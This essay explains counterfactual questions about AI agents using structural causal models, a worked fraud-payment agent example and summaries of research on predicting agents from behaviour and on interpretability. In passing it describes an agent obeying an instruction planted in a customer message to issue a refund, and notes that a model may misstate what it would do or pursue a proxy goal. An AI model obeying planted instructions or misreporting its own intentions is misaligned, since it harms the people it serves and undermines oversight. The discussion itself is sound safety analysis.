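# Known weights and unknown environments: where uncertainty about what an AI would have done comes from

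## Counterfactual questions and causal models

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different, such as whether a patient would have lived without the drug, or whether a driver would have stopped in time by braking a second earlier. Law and medicine depend on such questions. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives the example of a civil court, which holds a defendant responsible for an injury if it would probably not have happened without the defendant's actions.

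The same kind of question arises whenever an AI system does harm, and it seems easier to answer for an AI system than for a patient or a driver. Most current systems have a neural network at their core, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training fixes and that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the network again on the old input or a new one, or change a value halfway through the computation and look at the result, which no doctor can do with a patient. Whether the weights are enough to work out what the system would have done in other circumstances, and what would have followed, depends on the question and on what else one knows. The theory of causal models has exact terms for both.

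### A payment agent

Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle payment requests. The agent either pays each request at once or asks a member of staff to confirm it. It once received a request for a small amount and paid without asking. The sender was a fraudster, and the company lost the money.

Afterwards the company wants to know whether the agent would have paid had the amount been high, and whether the company would have avoided the loss had the agent asked. Both are single-case questions, which are counterfactual questions about one recorded occasion. An average question is about how often something would happen over a population of occasions, such as the share of requests on which the company would lose money if the agent asked about every request for a year. Before anyone switches the agent back on, somebody will also want to know whether any request would make it pay a fraudster.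 That is an all-inputs question, because it is about whether something holds for every input the network could receive. Fraudsters can write whatever they like, so the answer depends on the worst request anyone could send, which may not have come up in a year without losses.

We can calculate answers to these questions with a few invented numbers. In this example, one request in ten comes from a fraudster. Fraudsters ask for a high amount nine times in ten, and genuine senders do so half the time. The agent pays a low amount at once with probability 0.9 and a high amount with probability 0.2. If it asks the member of staff instead, they catch a fraud with probability 0.6. The amount is the network's only input here, so we can answer the all-inputs question by checking two inputs, and we find that the agent will usually pay a fraudster who asks for a low amount. A real network would take the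 whole text of the request as input, and there would be too many possible texts to check.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables, a function that computes each from its causes, and a probability distribution over the outside influences. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write it as ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩:

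- U is the set of exogenous variables, the outside influences that the model takes as given, such as an input or a random draw.
- V is the set of endogenous variables, whose values the model computes.
- F contains one function for each endogenous variable, vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the endogenous variables that act on vᵢ directly (its "parents") and uᵢ for the exogenous ones that do.
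- P(U) is the probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

If no variable affects itself through other variables, a complete setting of the exogenous variables, written u, determines the value of every other variable. Bareinboim and colleagues call such a setting a unit. In medicine a unit is usually a patient, while for the payment agent it is an occasion.

The payment model has four exogenous variables, all independent of one another. S is the sender, fraudster or genuine. N is a random number between 0 and 1 that stands for everything else that influences the amount. E is another such number, and it belongs to the sampler, the code that draws one output at random from the probabilities a network computes. C settles whether the member of staff, if asked, would catch a fraud on that occasion or miss it. Three functions then give the amount M, the action A and the loss L:

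- M = high if N < q(S), otherwise low, with q(fraudster) = 0.9 and q(genuine) = 0.5
- A = pay if E < p(M), otherwise ask, with p(low) = 0.9 and p(high) = 0.2
- L = loss if S = fraudster and either A = pay or C = miss, otherwise no loss

The network appears in this model only as p, the function that turns an amount into a probability of paying.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. Making the agent ask means replacing the second function with A = ask. The functions for M and L stay the same, and so does the distribution of S, N, E and C. Pearl writes this intervention as do(A = ask). The value L then takes for a given u is its potential response, L_ask(u).

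Setting a variable is different from observing it. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two dice, where an onlooker learns only the sum and the difference of the two numbers. If the onlooker observes a sum of 2, both dice show a one, so the difference must be zero. If someone instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, that is an intervention on the sum, and the chance that the difference is zero remains one in six.

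### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Each has its version for the payment agent.

At the level of association the question is what one observation implies about another. When the agent has asked, how often does the company lose money, and how often when it has paid at once? The model gives these numbers for a thousand requests:

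| Per thousand requests | Low amount | High amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |
| From fraudsters | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Paid at once | 414 | 108 | 522 |
| Paid at once, from fraudsters | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Staff asked | 46 | 432 | 478 |
| Staff asked, from fraudsters | 1 | 72 | 73 |

The company loses money on 27 of the 522 requests that the agent pays at once, or 5.2%. The agent asks the staff about the other 478, of which 73 are frauds. The staff miss four in ten of those frauds, about 29, so the company loses money on 6.1% of the requests the agent asks about. From the ledger alone, asking looks slightly worse than paying at once.

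The question at the level of intervention is what would happen if somebody changed the agent's behaviour. If it paid every request, the company would lose money on all hundred frauds, or 10% of requests. If it asked every time, the staff would miss forty of the frauds, or 4% of requests. Asking is therefore much safer. The ledger is misleading because the agent asks mostly about high amounts, which is where the fraudsters are.

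A counterfactual question starts from something that actually happened. For example, on the morning when the agent paid and the company lost the money, would asking have prevented the loss? Neither of the trials just described would answer this, because they give rates over many requests and the question is about one. Pearl makes the same point about medicine, where nobody can rerun an experiment without the drug on the subjects who already received it.

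Answers at the second and third levels can differ greatly. Bareinboim and colleagues work through a model of a drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms the others. Among patients who take the drug of their own accord or on a doctor's advice, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not take it. Survival would be 25% if everyone received the drug and 40% if no one did. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they received it. Applying the 25% from a perfect trial to these patients would overstate their chance of survival more than tenfold, because their deaths are evidence about what kind of patients they were.

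### How to compute a counterfactual

That use of evidence is the first step of the standard procedure, which is due to Pearl. The three steps are:

1. Infer the exogenous values from what happened (abduction).
2. Make the change, by intervening on the model (action).
3. Recompute the outcome with the exogenous values from step 1 (prediction).

One counterfactual question is whether asking would have prevented the loss. The agent paid and the company lost money, so the sender S was a fraudster. The agent paid a low amount, so E was below 0.9. The record contains nothing about C, since nobody consulted the member of staff, so its probabilities remain 0.6 and 0.4. Step 2 replaces the function for A with A = ask. In step 3 the sender is still a fraudster, so the loss depends only on C, and the probability that asking would have prevented it is 0.6. The network's weights don't affect that number,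 because the intervention overrides the network's choice.

They matter a great deal to the other single-case question, whether the agent would have paid had the amount been high. Given the evidence, E is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.9. With M set to high, the agent pays if E is below 0.2, so the probability that it would have paid is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. This is slightly higher than the 0.20 that a trial with high amounts would give, because the agent's actual payment is mild evidence of a low draw. If the company's software had logged the draw, the question could be answered without probabilities. For example, if the log showed E = 0.35, the agent would have asked.

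Both answers are counterfactual because the exogenous values carry over from the actual occasion to the imagined one. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, define a counterfactual distribution as a joint distribution over several interventions that share the same exogenous noise. Researchers who build world models, which are learned simulators of an environment, have recently begun to insist on this too. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) separates two similar tasks. In direct prediction, the simulator receives the traffic so far and a different manoeuvre, and generates a plausible continuation. In counterfactual prediction, it also receives what the traffic went on to do, so that the other cars move as they did that day. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) includes a warning that if the background factors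 change unnoticed, the simulation has altered the world along with the decision and so has not isolated the decision's effect.

An AI agent is easy to re-run, so a question about what would have happened in one particular run can easily turn into a question about what happens on average. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats an agent's run as an SCM to find out which step caused a failure. In an example close to the payment agent, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund, and the agent obeys. The method goes back to one step, redraws the agent's decision there, lets the run continue many times and counts how often the refund still happens. Each continuation also redraws all the later random choices. Shah acknowledges that an early, irrelevant step can therefore appear to matter, because redoing it also redoes the decisive later step. He corrects for this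 by taking the latest step at which a fresh decision still makes a measurable difference. The result is useful for debugging, but it describes how such runs tend to go from a given point. Recovering what would have happened in the actual run would require keeping the random draws the same across the branches, which Shah leaves for later work.

### Known models and identifiability

Anyone who has the whole model, both the functions and the distribution, can answer questions at all three levels with similar calculations. For an association, one evaluates the functions at every setting u and adds up P(u) over the settings that produce the event. For an intervention, one first replaces a function and then does the same. For a counterfactual, one evaluates both the original model and the altered one at each u, adds up P(u) over the settings that produce what happened in the first and the imagined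 outcome in the second, and divides by the total probability of the settings that fit what happened. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, by Yang and Bareinboim, gives the complete calculation for a model of diet and health with three yes-or-no exogenous variables. A table with one column for each of the eight settings lists what every variable would be under every possible intervention, so any causal question about the model can be answered by choosing columns and adding their probabilities.

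People seldom have the whole causal model. They have observational data, perhaps some experimental data, and assumptions about which variables affect which. An answer is identifiable if this evidence and these assumptions fix it uniquely, and non-identifiable if two models fit them equally well but give different answers. In *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2023) call a counterfactual query identifiable when every two models that respect the assumed causal diagram and reproduce the available distributions agree on the answer. If two such models disagree, more data of the same kind does not help, because both already match it. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that complete knowledge at one level almost never fixes the answers at the next, so this problem is common.

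The payment example shows how this happens. Suppose the company's ledger records amounts, actions and losses but not the reasons for the losses, and the company has also run both trials, one in which the agent always pays and one in which it always asks. The model above fits all of this data. So does a second model in which the staff catch every fraud, but asking delays payment, which leads to late fees on 4 of the 450 genuine requests for low amounts and 36 of the 450 for high amounts. The company still loses money on 10% of requests if the agent always pays and on 4% if it always asks, and each kind of ledger entry appears as often as before. But the probability that asking would have prevented the loss on the morning of the fraud is 0.6 under the first model and 1 under the second. Mixtures of the two models give every value in between. The agent's network is the same in all of them. If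 the ledger also recorded the reasons for losses, the company could tell these models apart, and the probability would be identifiable.

### The agent and its environment

An agent that pays one invoice and stops is a special case. Usually an agent acts, receives a result and acts again, so that its behaviour and its surroundings shape each other over many steps. Two equations describe the loop:

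- action = f(history, sampler noise)
- next observation = g(state, action, environment noise)

The history is everything the agent has received and done so far. The function f carries out the agent's policy, the rule it uses to turn its observations into an action or a probability for each action. The environment is everything outside the AI system that supplies its inputs and responds to its actions, including people. The state is the environment's condition at that moment, much of which the agent may never observe. The action and the noise also influence how the state changes from one step to the next. Written out step by step, the loop is a longer SCM like the one above. For the payment agent, f consists of p and the sampler. The sender's honesty is part of the state, and the staff member's vigilance, C, is environment noise.

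Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same boundary between agent and environment. They treat a physician whose decisions a learning agent only observes as part of that agent's environment, just like the patient's biology. They add that whether a variable is observed or exogenous depends on the observer. For example, a patient's DNA may be an unknown outside influence for one doctor but known to another who has it on file.

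Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, use a version of the loop to train agents. Their counterfactual is the one defined above, a different action under the same environmental noise. They divide that noise into a visible part, which one can deduce from what happened, and a hidden part, which one cannot. C is hidden, because once the agent has paid, nothing in the world shows how the member of staff would have responded. Kim and colleagues note that several SCMs can be consistent with the same probabilities of moving from state to state. Any of these SCMs will do for their purpose, which is to improve a policy on average, but not for an investigator who wants to know about one particular morning.

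*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) provides evidence that the two halves of the loop differ in what one can know about them. The paper studies an agent that configures a mobile phone network from an operator's written instructions, and estimates what would have happened if the operator had worded an instruction differently. The agent is built on a large language model (a neural network that generates text). The researchers have the network itself and the random draws, which their own software made, so they can replay the agent's half exactly. For the environment's half, they have only an approximate simulator and must infer the noise from the recorded outcome. In 100 test cases, their estimates of data throughput had a mean error of 0.15. Giving the agent the new instruction and running everything afresh produced an error of 0.28, even though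 the fresh runs used the real environment instead of the simplified simulator. In these tests, matching the noise of the original run mattered more than using the real environment. However, the "real" environment was itself an emulator, so the researchers could find the true answers by rerunning it with the same random seed. That is not possible with a live phone network or a company's accounts department, which have no seed to reuse.

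Someone who has the weights knows the network inside f. They may or may not know the rest of f, the sampler's draws, the function g, the state and the environment noise. When nobody can answer a counterfactual question about an AI system, which part of this loop is unknown?

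## What an AI's behaviour alone leaves undetermined

One possible source of the uncertainty is the agent's policy. Most people who deal with an AI system never see its weights. If the company rents its payment agent from a supplier, for example, it has only a ledger of what the agent received, what the agent did and what happened next. More than one policy may fit that ledger. The argument that the uncertainty lies inside the AI rests on a theorem about causal models and a 2025 paper that applies the same reasoning to AI agents.

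### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that complete knowledge at one causal level almost never settles every question at the next. Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie (2023) explain this theorem with pairs of models in *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality*. Given one model, one can find a second that agrees with it on every question about observations but gives different answers about interventions. The same holds between interventions and counterfactuals, apart from exceptional models.

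Ibeling and Icard give an example with two fair coins. The first determines X, which is 0 or 1. The second is hidden, and determines whether Y copies X or takes the opposite value. Whether an experimenter sets X to 0 or to 1, Y is 1 half the time, so X appears to have no effect. Yet on every occasion, changing X would have changed Y. In a second model, Y is a coin toss that X does not influence, so changing X would never have changed Y. Both models give the same probabilities for every observation and every experiment, even though they differ on what would have happened if X had been different.

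"Almost always" here means that the exceptions have measure zero in the space of possible models, much as a dart has no chance of hitting one exact point on a board. In one such exception, setting X to 1 always produces a Y of 1 and setting it to 0 always produces a Y of 0, so experiments would settle what would have happened on each occasion. Ibeling and Icard prove that statistical data can never verify that a model is one of these exceptions, even for someone who knows the order in which the variables take their values.

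The theorem allows a good deal of causal knowledge. It concerns whole levels, so people may still be able to answer particular questions at a higher level from data, and they can answer more of them with assumptions about which variables affect which. Where the data can't determine an answer, it may narrow the possibilities to a range. The theorem also applies only to people who have the data but not the mechanisms that produced it.

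### Two internal models behind one record

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an outsider can predict an AI agent in a new environment after watching it in a familiar one. They suppose that the agent's behaviour follows from a world model, which they represent as a structural causal model (SCM) of its surroundings. The SCM contains the agent's decision, its inputs, a utility Y between 0 and 1 that measures success, and possibly other variables. The agent takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model. The SCM fits the agent's behaviour, but Bellot and colleagues do not claim that the network literally stores one. They use the agent's "beliefs" to mean the probabilities that follow from the SCM.

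The observer cannot see the agent's world model but knows the agent's utility and how often each outcome followed each possible decision. Bellot and colleagues also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its world model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision in the familiar environment. This is plausible for an agent that learned there by trial and error.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Y is 1 if the patient does well. Z stands for the patient's blood pressure, which also affects the outcome and can be 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can observe a patient's type. The AI is now to treat people who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everyone, and the AI knows this. The table lists the outcomes under two possible world models, A and B:

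| Patient type | Z without second drug | Y without second drug, treatment 0 / 1 (both models) | Y with Z set to 1, treatment 0 / 1 (model A) | Y with Z set to 1, treatment 0 / 1 (model B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

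Without the second drug, the two models agree, so an AI with either one would behave the same way and leave the same record. With the second drug, an AI with model A expects 0.8 from treatment 1 and 0.2 from treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 1. An AI with model B expects 0.4 from treatment 1 and 0.8 from treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 0. The disagreement comes entirely from types 2, 3 and 5, for which the record contains only outcomes when Z is 0. Types 1 and 4 already had a Z of 1, so the second drug doesn't affect them.

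### When a record rules out a decision

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the record of its behaviour rules out at least one decision, regardless of which compatible world model the agent has. The agent is strongly predictable if the record rules out every decision but one. When there are only two treatments to choose from, the two definitions are equivalent.

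To rule out a decision d′, the observer needs another decision d that is better in every compatible model. The difference in expected utility between d and d′, according to the agent's own model, is the agent's preference gap. Their first theorem gives the exact condition under which this gap must be positive. Let z be the value that the change imposes and c the inputs that the agent sees. The condition uses three numbers from the record of what follows each decision d:

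- m_d is the share of cases that already had both the value z and the inputs c.
- s_d is the average utility in those cases, multiplied by m_d.
- r_d is the share of cases that had some value other than z.

The lowest possible expected utility of d is s_d / (m_d + r_d). The highest possible expected utility of d′ is (s_d′ + r_d′) / (m_d′ + r_d′). The record rules out d′ if and only if, for some d, the lowest value for d is larger than the highest value for d′.

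The change does not affect cases that already had the value z, so a grounded agent's model must agree with the record about m_d and s_d. The record does not show how the other cases, whose share is r_d, would turn out at z. In the worst case for d, they would all show the inputs c and all fail, which increases the denominator but not the numerator. In the best case for d′, they would all show c and all succeed, which increases both the numerator and the denominator. When the condition fails, Bellot and colleagues construct a world model that fits the record and in which d′ is at least as good as d.

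The medical AI has no other inputs, so both denominators are 1. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is then 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, which is the gap in model B. For treatment 0 over treatment 1, it is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Both numbers are negative, so the record rules out neither treatment. The record still provides some information, because without any data both bounds would be −1.

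The same calculation works for payments. Suppose the company rents a new agent whose only aim is to avoid losses. The company has records of what follows when the agent pays and when it asks. It then starts combining bills, so that every request is for a high amount, and tells the agent so. In the record, 540 of every thousand requests were for high amounts. The company would have avoided a loss on 504 of these if the agent asked and on 450 if it paid at once. The other 460 requests were for low amounts, and the record doesn't show how they would turn out as high ones. The lowest possible advantage of asking is therefore 0.504 − (0.450 + 0.460), or about −0.41. For instance, the agent's world model might include late fees whenever it asks about a combined bill. So the company can't be sure that the agent will ask, even though asking was safer for both low and high amounts. At the same rate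 of fraud among high amounts, the company could use the record to rule out paying only if more than 91% of requests were for high amounts.

More evidence can narrow the range. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an agent in several environments, each with some of the relevant variables already fixed, gives bounds at least as tight as observing it in one. Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the agent is only approximately grounded, so that its probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (the largest error for any event), the medical bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. The two lower figures come from randomly sampling nearby distributions. If each treatment's probabilities can be off by the full 0.1, the exact minimums are slightly lower, at −0.6 and −0.9.

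### Vague changes, fairness and harm

The second drug is a precisely defined change, but often an agent will know only that something is different, for example that it now works in another hospital with other patients. Bellot and colleagues prove a much stronger result for this case. If the agent knows which variables have changed but not how, the preference gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. No record of past behaviour, however long, then rules out any decision, because the agent could interpret the change in too many ways.

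Information about the new environment helps somewhat. Suppose the medical AI learns that 90% of its new patients have a Z of 1, compared with 40% before. For patients with a Z of 1, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 is then about −0.55, but the lowest possible advantage of treatment 0 is still −1.

Bellot and colleagues also ask what an observer can learn about an agent's view of its own decisions. They use a counterfactual definition of fairness, under which a decision is fair to someone if it would have had the same expected utility had that person belonged to another group. The fairness gap is the difference between the two utilities according to the agent's world model. If members of a group succeed 70% of the time, the gap can be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so behaviour never shows whether an agent regards its decisions as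 unfair or close to fair in this sense. Behaviour does, however, constrain a measure of direct discrimination, which compares the groups while holding everything else fixed.

Harm can at least be bounded. Here it means the probability that a patient does badly under the chosen treatment but would have done well under a default one. This probability is at least the default's success rate minus the chosen treatment's success rate, and at most the smaller of the default's success rate and the chosen treatment's failure rate. In the medical example, with treatment 1 chosen and treatment 0 as the default, harm is between 0 and 0.4. Its true value is 0.2 in both world models, since only patients of type 3 do well under treatment 0 and badly under treatment 1.

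### How much depends on the assumptions

All of this assumes that the agent maximises a utility the observer knows. If the original payment agent's utility is avoiding losses, it does not maximise it, because it pays nine in ten low requests immediately, although asking would avoid more losses at either amount. It may be a poor maximiser, or its training may also have rewarded it for saving staff time, and the observer cannot tell which from the ledger.

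Bellot and colleagues relax both assumptions. An imperfect maximiser may ignore small differences in utility, so an observer can rule out a decision only if another is better by more than a margin λ. The agent may also have learned to pursue a proxy for the intended utility. If nothing connects the proxy to the utility that the observer measures, the record doesn't constrain the agent's choices at all. If the proxy indicates success in at least 90% of the cases where the measured utility does, the medical bounds become −0.64 and −0.82.

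Giving up these assumptions therefore makes the agent harder to predict, which strengthens the case for uncertainty about its internals. Other assumptions would tighten the bounds, such as that no hidden factor influences both Z and Y once some third variable is taken into account. The bounds also treat every compatible world model equally, however contrived. Training may favour some models over others, and an observer who could justify weighting them by plausibility would get sharper predictions.

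Bellot and colleagues make a more basic assumption, that a single consistent world model produces the agent's behaviour. They accept that this may be unrealistic for some systems, and that their bounds may be unreliable where feedback is important. They also leave out what an AI tells people about itself. People could ask a language model what it would do, but it might then do something else.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

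Richens and Everitt also worked on *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), whose result looks like the opposite. The paper proves that one can reconstruct an accurate model of an agent's environment from its policy alone, provided the agent is good at a wide range of goals with many steps. The method treats the agent as a black box, so it works even if the agent's weights are private.

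We can find the probability that a certain action, taken in a certain state, leads to a certain result by making an agent choose between two bets. We give it a goal that it can achieve either by starting with move A and having the result then occur at most k times in 100 tries, or by starting with move B and having the result occur more than k times. A competent agent picks the bet it is more likely to win. If the true probability is 0.6, the best agent bets on "more than k" for every k up to 59 and on "at most k" from 60 onwards, so the point at which it switches reveals the probability.

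For a true probability p, the error of the estimate is at most √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))), where n is the largest number of successive sub-goals that the agent can handle and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With p = 0.6 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for one that succeeds half as often. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error was low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The method cannot work for agents that pursue only immediate results, because Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy can be optimal whatever the environment's probabilities are.

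The original proof requires an agent that never randomises and observes its environment completely. This would exclude the payment agent, which randomises and observes only part of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For a randomising agent, the failure rate δ must be below one half, and the reconstruction is less accurate.

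These results are compatible with those of Bellot and colleagues, because the method recovers only the probability of each result after each action. In the medical example, these are the probabilities of Z and Y after each treatment, which the observer already has. World models A and B agree on all of them, so even a perfect reconstruction would not reveal which treatment the AI would choose for patients on the second drug. Richens and colleagues similarly note that if two variables change in the same step, the recovered probabilities almost never show which of them influences the other. An agent can therefore pursue new goals well without that knowledge, but needs it to adapt to changes in the environment. They suggest that there may be a version of Pearl's hierarchy for agents, in which different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge.

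The method also recovers the environment's actual probabilities, which may differ from the agent's beliefs. Recovering the beliefs requires assuming that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own world model.

Bellot and colleagues trace the uncertainty about an agent's choices in new environments to "our lack of information about the AI's underlying cognition and internal mechanisms". This is correct for the observer they describe, who knows the agent's utility, the change to the environment and the results of every past decision, and lacks only the world model. But someone who has the AI's weights could run it on the case of a patient who takes the second drug and see which treatment it chooses. They still could not determine from the hospital's records whether that patient would then recover, because models A and B fit those records equally well as descriptions of the patients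 themselves.

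## A network with known weights as its own causal model

A neural network is itself a structural causal model (SCM), and the weights supply the parameters of its functions, so a person with the medical AI's weights can find out which treatment it would choose. Researchers who study patients or economies have to infer from data which variables affect which, and how strongly, but a neural network's program and weights already specify this.

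### The parts of a network and the parts of an SCM

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from earlier layers, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function to the sums. The results are the layer's activations, and each position in the list of results is a neuron. One run from input to output is a forward pass.

These parts correspond to the four parts of an SCM:

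- The inputs are the exogenous variables, since nothing inside the network determines them.
- The activations and outputs are the endogenous variables.
- The layers' calculations, with the trained weights filled in, are the functions.
- The probability distribution describes how often each input occurs in the situations of interest.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) states that "the compute graph is the causal graph". A compute graph has an arrow from one number to another if the program uses the first to calculate the second. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it affects directly. For a network, the two graphs have the same arrows. The arrows form no loops, because each layer uses only earlier layers. In a typical language model, the calculations for one piece of text also never use those for later pieces. The input therefore determines every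 other value.

Researchers can also intervene on a network as they would on a causal model. To set a neuron to 1, they overwrite its activation during the forward pass and let the run continue. Only the values that depend on that neuron can change. Researchers can check that the intervention left all other mechanisms alone, because the rest of the code and the weights are the same as before, whereas in a hospital they would have to argue for this.

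The SCM describes what causes the network's outputs, whether or not the network has learned anything about causes in the world. McGrath and colleagues say they are not claiming that networks form causal models of their training data.

### How the idea developed

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, wrote that neural networks "can be trivially interpreted as SCMs" (structural causal models) and credited earlier work from 2017. They treat the exogenous variables as outside causes of the inputs, so that several inputs can share a cause. They also prove that one can remove the hidden neurons (those between input and output) by substituting each function into the next, which leaves a smaller SCM that links inputs directly to outputs. For networks that feed their activations back into themselves, they unroll the loop over time, so that the activations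 at one step cause those at the next.

According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), researchers began to alter activations in 2017 and 2018. Most earlier work had only inspected them or looked for correlations. Some researchers forced individual neurons on or off in networks that generate images. In 2020, a method that scored neurons by their causal effect on the output made such experiments popular.

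McGrath and colleagues tested a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on a different statement. Often a later layer made up for much of the damage, and in the middle of the network this restored about 70% of the lost support for the model's original answer. Someone who judged a layer's importance from its usual contribution would therefore have overestimated the effect of removing it. Running the altered forward pass measured the effect correctly because it included the later layers' response.

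McGrath and colleagues describe their position as almost the opposite of the usual one in causal analysis. They know the causal model "with complete certainty", can carry out long chains of interventions quickly, and can read every variable at once, but most of the variables have no obvious meaning.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, likewise accept that, in an obvious sense, people already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. They study deterministic networks, so they leave probability out of their models. They also treat giving the network an input as an intervention that overwrites a placeholder value. With either convention, a network without loops has exactly one solution for each combination of input and interventions.

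Recent papers start from the correspondence between networks and SCMs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls it standard in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), and points out that it contains no randomness of its own. A given input and intervention therefore always produce the same state. These papers offer no evidence for the correspondence and need none, because it follows from the definitions of a network and an SCM.

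### A network worked by hand

Suppose the company gives its payment agent a new network that is small enough to run on paper. It has two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the sender is in the company's records and 0 otherwise. The second, x₂, is 1 if the amount is high and 0 if it is low. There are two hidden neurons and one output, the score z:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- z = 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

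ReLU is a common function in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The agent pays if z is above 0 and otherwise asks a member of staff. Unlike the original agent, this one makes no random draw.

Suppose a known sender requests a low amount, so the input is (1, 0). Then h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and z is 1.5, and the agent pays. We run the network on (1, 1) to find out what it would have done if the amount had been high. Now h₁ is 0, h₂ is 1 and z is −1.5, so the agent would have asked.

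There are only four possible inputs, so we can also answer the all-inputs question:

| Sender | Amount | Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | z | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Low | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | Ask |
| Unknown | High | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | Ask |
| Known | Low | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | Pay |
| Known | High | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | Ask |

The agent never pays an unknown sender at once, and it never pays a high amount at once. A real network has too many possible inputs for such a table. Even here, the table doesn't settle whether the agent would ever pay a fraudster, because that depends on whether a fraudster can pass for a known sender, for example by taking over a supplier's email account.

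We can also intervene on the hidden neurons. If we run the network on (1, 1) but force h₁ to be 1, then z = 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the agent pays. The other hidden neuron keeps its value of 1, because h₁ does not affect it.

Such interventions show how the amount influences the decision. For a known sender, raising the amount from low to high lowers z from 1.5 to −1.5. If we raise the amount but hold h₂ at its old value of 0, z falls to −0.5 and the agent asks, so the change in h₁ is enough to stop the payment. If we hold h₁ at its old value of 1 instead, the agent still pays, because the change in h₂ alone lowers z only to 0.5.

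Nobody could work this out just by seeing the agent's decision on every input. Suppose the weight on h₁ were 1 instead of 2. The agent would make the same four decisions, but forcing h₁ to be 1 on the input (1, 1) would give z = −0.5, and the agent would ask. The two networks would behave differently only after an internal change, and the company can tell which one it has by reading the weights.

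No request would make h₁ and h₂ both 1, so the forced run puts the network into a state it never reaches in normal operation. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, avoids such states by altering the input until the chosen neurons become less active, instead of overwriting them. We can compute the result of either method exactly, but researchers disagree about what such results show about how a network normally works.

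### Counterfactuals by forward pass

The first step in computing a counterfactual, inferring the exogenous values from what happened, is usually the hardest. For a patient who has died, these values include everything about the body and the disease that nobody measured, and the doctor can at best assign probabilities to them.

For a deterministic network, the exogenous values are the input. If the company has a record of the input, the first step consists of looking it up. The second step changes the input or overwrites an activation, and the third is a forward pass. The answer is a definite output instead of a probability. (An agent that picks its output at random needs a record of the random draw as well.)

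Without a record of the input, the company must again infer what it was. If the company knows only that the small network asked, any of three inputs could have led to that. Whether the agent would have paid if the amount had been low then depends on whether the sender was known.

A forward pass also takes little computation. As a rule of thumb, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied has 7 billion weights, so it needs about 14 billion operations per token, or 14 trillion for a payment request of 1,000 tokens. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second would take 0.14 seconds. A network that used a trillion weights for every token would need 20 seconds on the same chip, or a fifth of a second on a hundred such chips if they shared the work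 perfectly. Real runs take longer, since chips seldom reach full speed and the rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text. A written reply also requires a further pass for each new token, but the total for a single input is still small.

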